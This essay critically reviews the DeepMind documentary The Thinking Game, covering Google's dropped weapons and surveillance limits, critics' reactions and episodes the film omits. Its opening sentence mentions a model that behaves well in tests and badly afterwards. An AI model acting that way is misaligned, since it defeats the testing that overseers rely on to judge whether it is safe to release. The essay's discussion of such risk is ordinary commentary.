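Hassabis has favoured releasing models in stages, first to testers who attack them, then to a small group of users, and then to the public. This is a reasonable compromise for ordinary faults, but it offers less protection against a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

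### Did Google keep its promise?

The film includes a statement that Google agreed to limits on military and surveillance use when it bought DeepMind. Some such agreement seems to have existed. According to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, former Google senior vice-president Alan Eustace indicated that Hassabis accepted the sale on the understanding that Google would take an ethical approach to AI. The companies have not published the contract, so it is unclear how binding the promise was.

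One safeguard, an independent ethics board, was reportedly a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, but it met once, informally, in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, gives this history in a post quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary.

Google made a broader public commitment in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its new AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke international norms. They were still in force when the film premiered in June 2024, but some staff already doubted them. *Time* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts.

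In February 2025 Google dropped both exclusions, ending its public ban on weapons work. Hassabis and Manyika announced the change in a joint blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google put the film on YouTube for free nine months later, in November.

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, resigned over what happened next and gives the fullest account of it in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He writes that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies in early 2026 to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 staff at DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed those lines.

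Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee military use. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and Turner says nothing came of it. Google signed the contract around the end of April. According to Turner, it has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its terms are weaker than those OpenAI accepted.

Turner is not neutral, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations. The contract permits any lawful use, but that does not show that the Pentagon has put Google's models into autonomous weapons. Still, the contract is very hard to reconcile with the promise in the film. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the announcement removing the weapons ban.

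City AM's critic had found Hassabis sincere but "somewhat too trusting of his benefactors". That was a good judgement, although a lenient one, since Hassabis helped to announce the change.

### What Hassabis has said since

The film gives no firm date for AGI. Hassabis hopes to see it in his lifetime, and by the end the film presents it as approaching. DeepMind has since predicted AGI by 2030 and warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity", in a 145-page safety paper published in April 2025, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025). Two months later, Hassabis told Wired that building the first AI systems unsafely or with the wrong values could be "very bad" (*Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*, 2025).

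His hopes have grown too. In a July 2026 essay, he predicted perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The economics writer Noah Smith calculated what this would mean if taken literally. American living standards rose fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that rise in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold increase in ten years, or about 48% growth a year.

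Unlike the film, the essay also makes a specific proposal. Hassabis wants an American standards body for the leading AI laboratories, modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. At first, companies would voluntarily share models with it for up to 30 days before release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with the film's claim about inevitability, because a coordinated slowdown is only possible if companies can choose how fast AGI arrives.

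Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that the proposal had no plan for when tests found a model dangerous. Another critic, Eli Tyre, asked whether it would cover models that companies use internally and never release. That is a serious gap, since a laboratory could use such a model to build more powerful ones.

Soares also complained that Hassabis wrote only that "experts disagree" about the risk, when they disagree over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. The film gives no such figures either, but it is franker than the essay about what a catastrophe might be.

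## Is the film promotion for DeepMind?

*The Thinking Game* is promotion for DeepMind, although it is more honest than most promotion. It shows failed experiments openly and gives some time to people who fear AI. But Google paid for it, the critics who appear in it talk about AI in general and hardly mention DeepMind, and it leaves out several episodes in which the company looked careless or less independent than its founders wanted.

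### What the critics thought

Few professional critics reviewed the film. The review-collecting website Rotten Tomatoes lists only two reviews, compared with ten for Kohs's earlier film *AlphaGo*. Most reviews came out around the festival screenings in 2024 or the British cinema release in March 2025. The free YouTube release, which brought hundreds of millions of views, came eight months later, so nearly all of the film's audience saw it after most of the reviews had been published.

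The harshest review came from Next Best Picture, an American film website, which gave it 2 out of 10. Its critic wrote that films like this "play like advertisements" and called them "PR-influenced portfolios for their subjects".

That may be right, but the review is poor evidence for it. The critic seems to have taken AlphaFold for a chatbot, and doubted that a chatbot would have done wonders for vaccines. The critic also mocked a remark about having the tallest ladder when you want to reach the moon, treating it as a slick answer to people who worry about AI. The remark is actually about DeepMind's disappointing protein predictions in 2018, and it comes in one of the film's frankest moments, just after someone admits "we knew we sucked".

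Leslie Felperin, reviewing the film in *The Guardian* on 19 March 2025, called it a "competent, fluent documentary" and an approachable introduction to AGI, but thought it sometimes felt like a "corporate video".

Most of the other critics liked it. Victoria Luxford of City AM and Rich Cline of Shadows on the Wall both gave it 4 out of 5, in reviews that Rotten Tomatoes dates to 24 March 2025. Luxford called it a "well-explained tribute to innovation", and Cline praised its pace and its care in bringing the audience along. Meredith Taylor, in a short review for Filmuforia on 10 March 2025, called it "compelling and watchable". Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily defended it most strongly, calling it "an honest account that never descends to being propagandist".

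Two other favourable reviews had reservations. The Reviews Hub called *The Thinking Game* "ultimately a celebratory film" with "muted warnings". Nada Mucho's *VIFF 2024 Review* (2024), written after the Vancouver festival screening, found neither fearmongering nor blind optimism in the film, but noted its "TED Talk vibes".

Next Best Picture's critic complained about "ego-stroking commendations". That is much the same as calling the film a hagiography, a portrait so admiring that it leaves out or excuses its subject's faults, though the critic did not use that word.

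The favourable reviews are better evidence for the charge, because they show what people believed after watching the film. The Reviews Hub introduced Hassabis and John Jumper as "the scientists behind Artificial General Intelligence", as if AGI already existed. Stimpson wrote that Hassabis hoped AGI would one day predict protein structures and that he eventually succeeded, which confuses AlphaFold with AGI. Nada Mucho told readers they would leave the film realising that AGI is inevitable, probably within their lifetimes.

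All three reviewers overestimated either what DeepMind had built or how certain its goal was, even though they watched the film closely enough to write about it. Those overestimates would serve any company's marketing well.

### Google's part in the film

DeepMind's owner paid for the film and released it, so the film's subject was involved in making and distributing it.

Audiences learned little about this from the reviews. Luxford wondered what role Google might play in DeepMind's future, but did not mention that Google had paid for the film. Taylor described Kohs as his own producer, which makes the film sound independent. The critics may not have known about Google's involvement, since the festival credits did not name it. The blog post *The thinking game and DeepMind story* (2026) recommended the film and disclosed that the company had co-produced it.

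The funding gives viewers a reason to check who gets to speak and what the film leaves out. It does not prove by itself that the film is promotion, since a company can pay for an honest film.

### Critics of AI, but not of DeepMind

Next Best Picture complained that people worried about AI get only a few snippets of airtime, while Luxford thought they "are given their time". The film's first passage about danger, during the StarCraft match, supports the complaint. The warnings last about 70 seconds, from the remark about gunpowder and firecrackers until a speaker turns to the wonderful things technology can do. The story of the chess game that Hassabis resigned in Liechtenstein gets more than two minutes. However, the film does return to the dangers later.

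Most of the people who appear in the film are insiders. Film Review Daily lists twelve of them, though it leaves out Stuart Russell. Seven of the twelve have worked at DeepMind, two are Hassabis's parents, and one, Eric Schmidt, was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind. The other two are the journalist Kenneth Cukier and the political scientist Margaret Levi.

Stimpson argued that the film is a look back at a decade of research, with Hassabis at the centre, and isn't meant as a debate about the abuse of AI. This is a good answer to the complaint about airtime, because a documentary about a research lab doesn't have to give equal time to the lab's critics.

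Kohs's film should probably include someone who thinks DeepMind is badly run, but it doesn't. Its sceptics warn about war, surveillance and losing control of AI. They do not discuss whether DeepMind has handled data properly, whether Google is a suitable owner, or whether Hassabis should be trying to build AGI at all.

The film comes closest to a challenge when an interviewer asks Hassabis about the promise he obtained from Google on military and surveillance use. He confirms it and calls autonomous weapons "just a very bad idea". The film then returns to the StarCraft match without a follow-up question about what Google had agreed to or who would enforce it.

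The general warnings may even help DeepMind. If AGI could be as dangerous as the atomic bomb, viewers will want thoughtful people to build it, and the film has introduced them to such people at one laboratory. Earlier in the film, a speaker says that it will matter who builds AI. Both this and the claim that AGI will arrive whatever DeepMind does are positions in the debate. Stimpson's defence would be stronger if the film had covered only the research.

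### The failures it does show

The best argument against calling the film an advertisement is that it shows so much failure. The researchers nearly give up on Pong. AlphaStar loses its live match in front of an audience. Kohs then spends about five minutes on AlphaFold's struggles in 2018 and what the team learned from them.

Those minutes are uncomfortable for DeepMind. One person worries that the team will only take the field "from really bad answers to moderately bad answers". Another recalls that quite a few colleagues thought the project was a fool's errand. A third, who has run a laboratory for nearly 50 years, says that research fails 80 or 90% of the time and that half the job is keeping colleagues cheerful. A marketing department would probably have cut most of this.

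However, DeepMind later overcame each of these failures, or could at least be proud of the attempt. They make the eventual success more satisfying, much as an early defeat does in a sports film. None harmed anyone outside the laboratory or involved a decision that Hassabis would have to defend.

*The thinking game and DeepMind story* asks for more about setbacks and says the story "feels too smooth". That criticism is unfair to the protein scenes, but it accurately describes how the film treats DeepMind as a company.

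### Four episodes the film leaves out

**The Royal Free patient data.** In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have a serious kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients what it was doing.

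The finding was against the hospital, not DeepMind, but DeepMind admitted it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. Clinicians reported that Streams saved them time, so a fair account would not have been wholly damaging to the company.

Even so, a scene about DeepMind's handling of medical records would have changed how viewers heard the film's rejection of "move fast and break things". The company had already moved too fast with those records, which people care about a great deal. The scene would also have shown that good intentions and useful technology do not guarantee that a company treats people properly.

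The film's founding scenes show Hassabis persuading Shane Legg to start a company, but omit the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, who led DeepMind's work on practical uses of its technology, including Streams. DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August 2019, and he moved to Google at the end of that year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2021 that DeepMind had removed most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Suleyman apologised, saying he had driven people too hard.

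This omission is reasonable in one sense, since Suleyman did not build AlphaFold and by the premiere was working for Microsoft, a competitor. But without him, DeepMind looks like a company founded by two scientists who wanted to do pure research. Including him would have shown that its founders also wanted, from early on, to change hospitals and other institutions, and that one of them left after serious complaints about how he managed people.

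*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

The film doesn't mention that DeepMind's leaders were trying, and failing, to get more independence from Google while Kohs was filming there. This is the hardest omission to excuse, because the film itself raises the subject of independence. Someone who used to have lunch with Hassabis recalls the worry before the sale that a commercial owner might be "breathing down their necks" for a financial return. A speaker then explains that DeepMind was able to join Google but "run independently in London" and "do pure research", which may well describe the first years after the sale.

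Knowing about the talks would have given viewers good reason to doubt that DeepMind's own principles could control what happened to its technology. It would also have given them reason to credit Hassabis, since he and his colleagues had seen the problem and tried to fix it.

ChatGPT's success put Google under pressure to produce a competitor. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 to speed up its AI development, and the combined group's main job became building Gemini.

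Kohs had time to include this, since the film opens with news coverage of the first global AI safety summit, held in November 2023, more than six months after the merger. The opening also includes a news clip about an "AI arms race", but the film does not explain how that race changed DeepMind. A laboratory whose people had been glad not to deal with products was now responsible for one of Google's most important ones. A few minutes on this would have made the ending less triumphant and much more informative about who was likely to build AGI, and under what pressure.

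The usual defence of omissions like these is length, and *The thinking game and DeepMind story* says the film covered all that a single 84-minute documentary realistically could. Kohs did have to be selective, and a film about AlphaFold does not need a complete corporate history. But he spent about five minutes on Hassabis's first computer and his teenage job at Bullfrog, and he could have covered the independence talks in two sentences.

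### Could an outsider have done better?

Kohs's access let him film the protein team's disappointment in 2018 as it happened, which an outsider could not have done. But it doesn't explain why the film leaves out the four episodes above. Newspapers had reported all of them before the premiere, so Kohs could have mentioned them without getting into a private meeting. He may have worried that DeepMind would stop cooperating if the film were more critical. That would be understandable, but it would also mean that he left things out to keep his access.

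Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, is a useful comparison because Mallaby also got close to his subject. *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (Software Engineering Daily, 2026) reports that he drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, starting just as ChatGPT set off the AI boom. He also drew on Hassabis's estranged co-founder and rivals, and on academic pioneers of AI who now fear for human survival.

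The book therefore includes people who have reasons to disagree with Hassabis, and it covers the competition with OpenAI, which the film leaves out. The film also has nothing comparable to Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was late to appreciate transformers.

Mallaby's access may have softened his account too, since it is hard to write harshly about someone after spending thirty hours with them. He also began after AlphaFold had succeeded, so he could not observe the doubts firsthand as Kohs did. The book is more useful for understanding DeepMind as a business, while the film better shows what the research felt like.

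Two documentaries from 2026 draw on more of the AI industry. For *The AI Doc*, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell interviewed Hassabis, his competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and people who fear that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Elon Musk agreed but never showed up, according to Brian Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026). Tallerico thought the film explored both the dangers and the benefits, but did not press hard enough on whether the benefits would reach people who are not rich. Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* features Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns against them. TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* (2026) reports that it spends almost no time on AI's possible benefits, so it is about as one-sided as *The Thinking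 Game*, in the opposite direction. Neither critic reported who paid for the film, so the clearest difference from *The Thinking Game* is that both newer films feature Hassabis alongside his competitors and people who think his industry may end in disaster.
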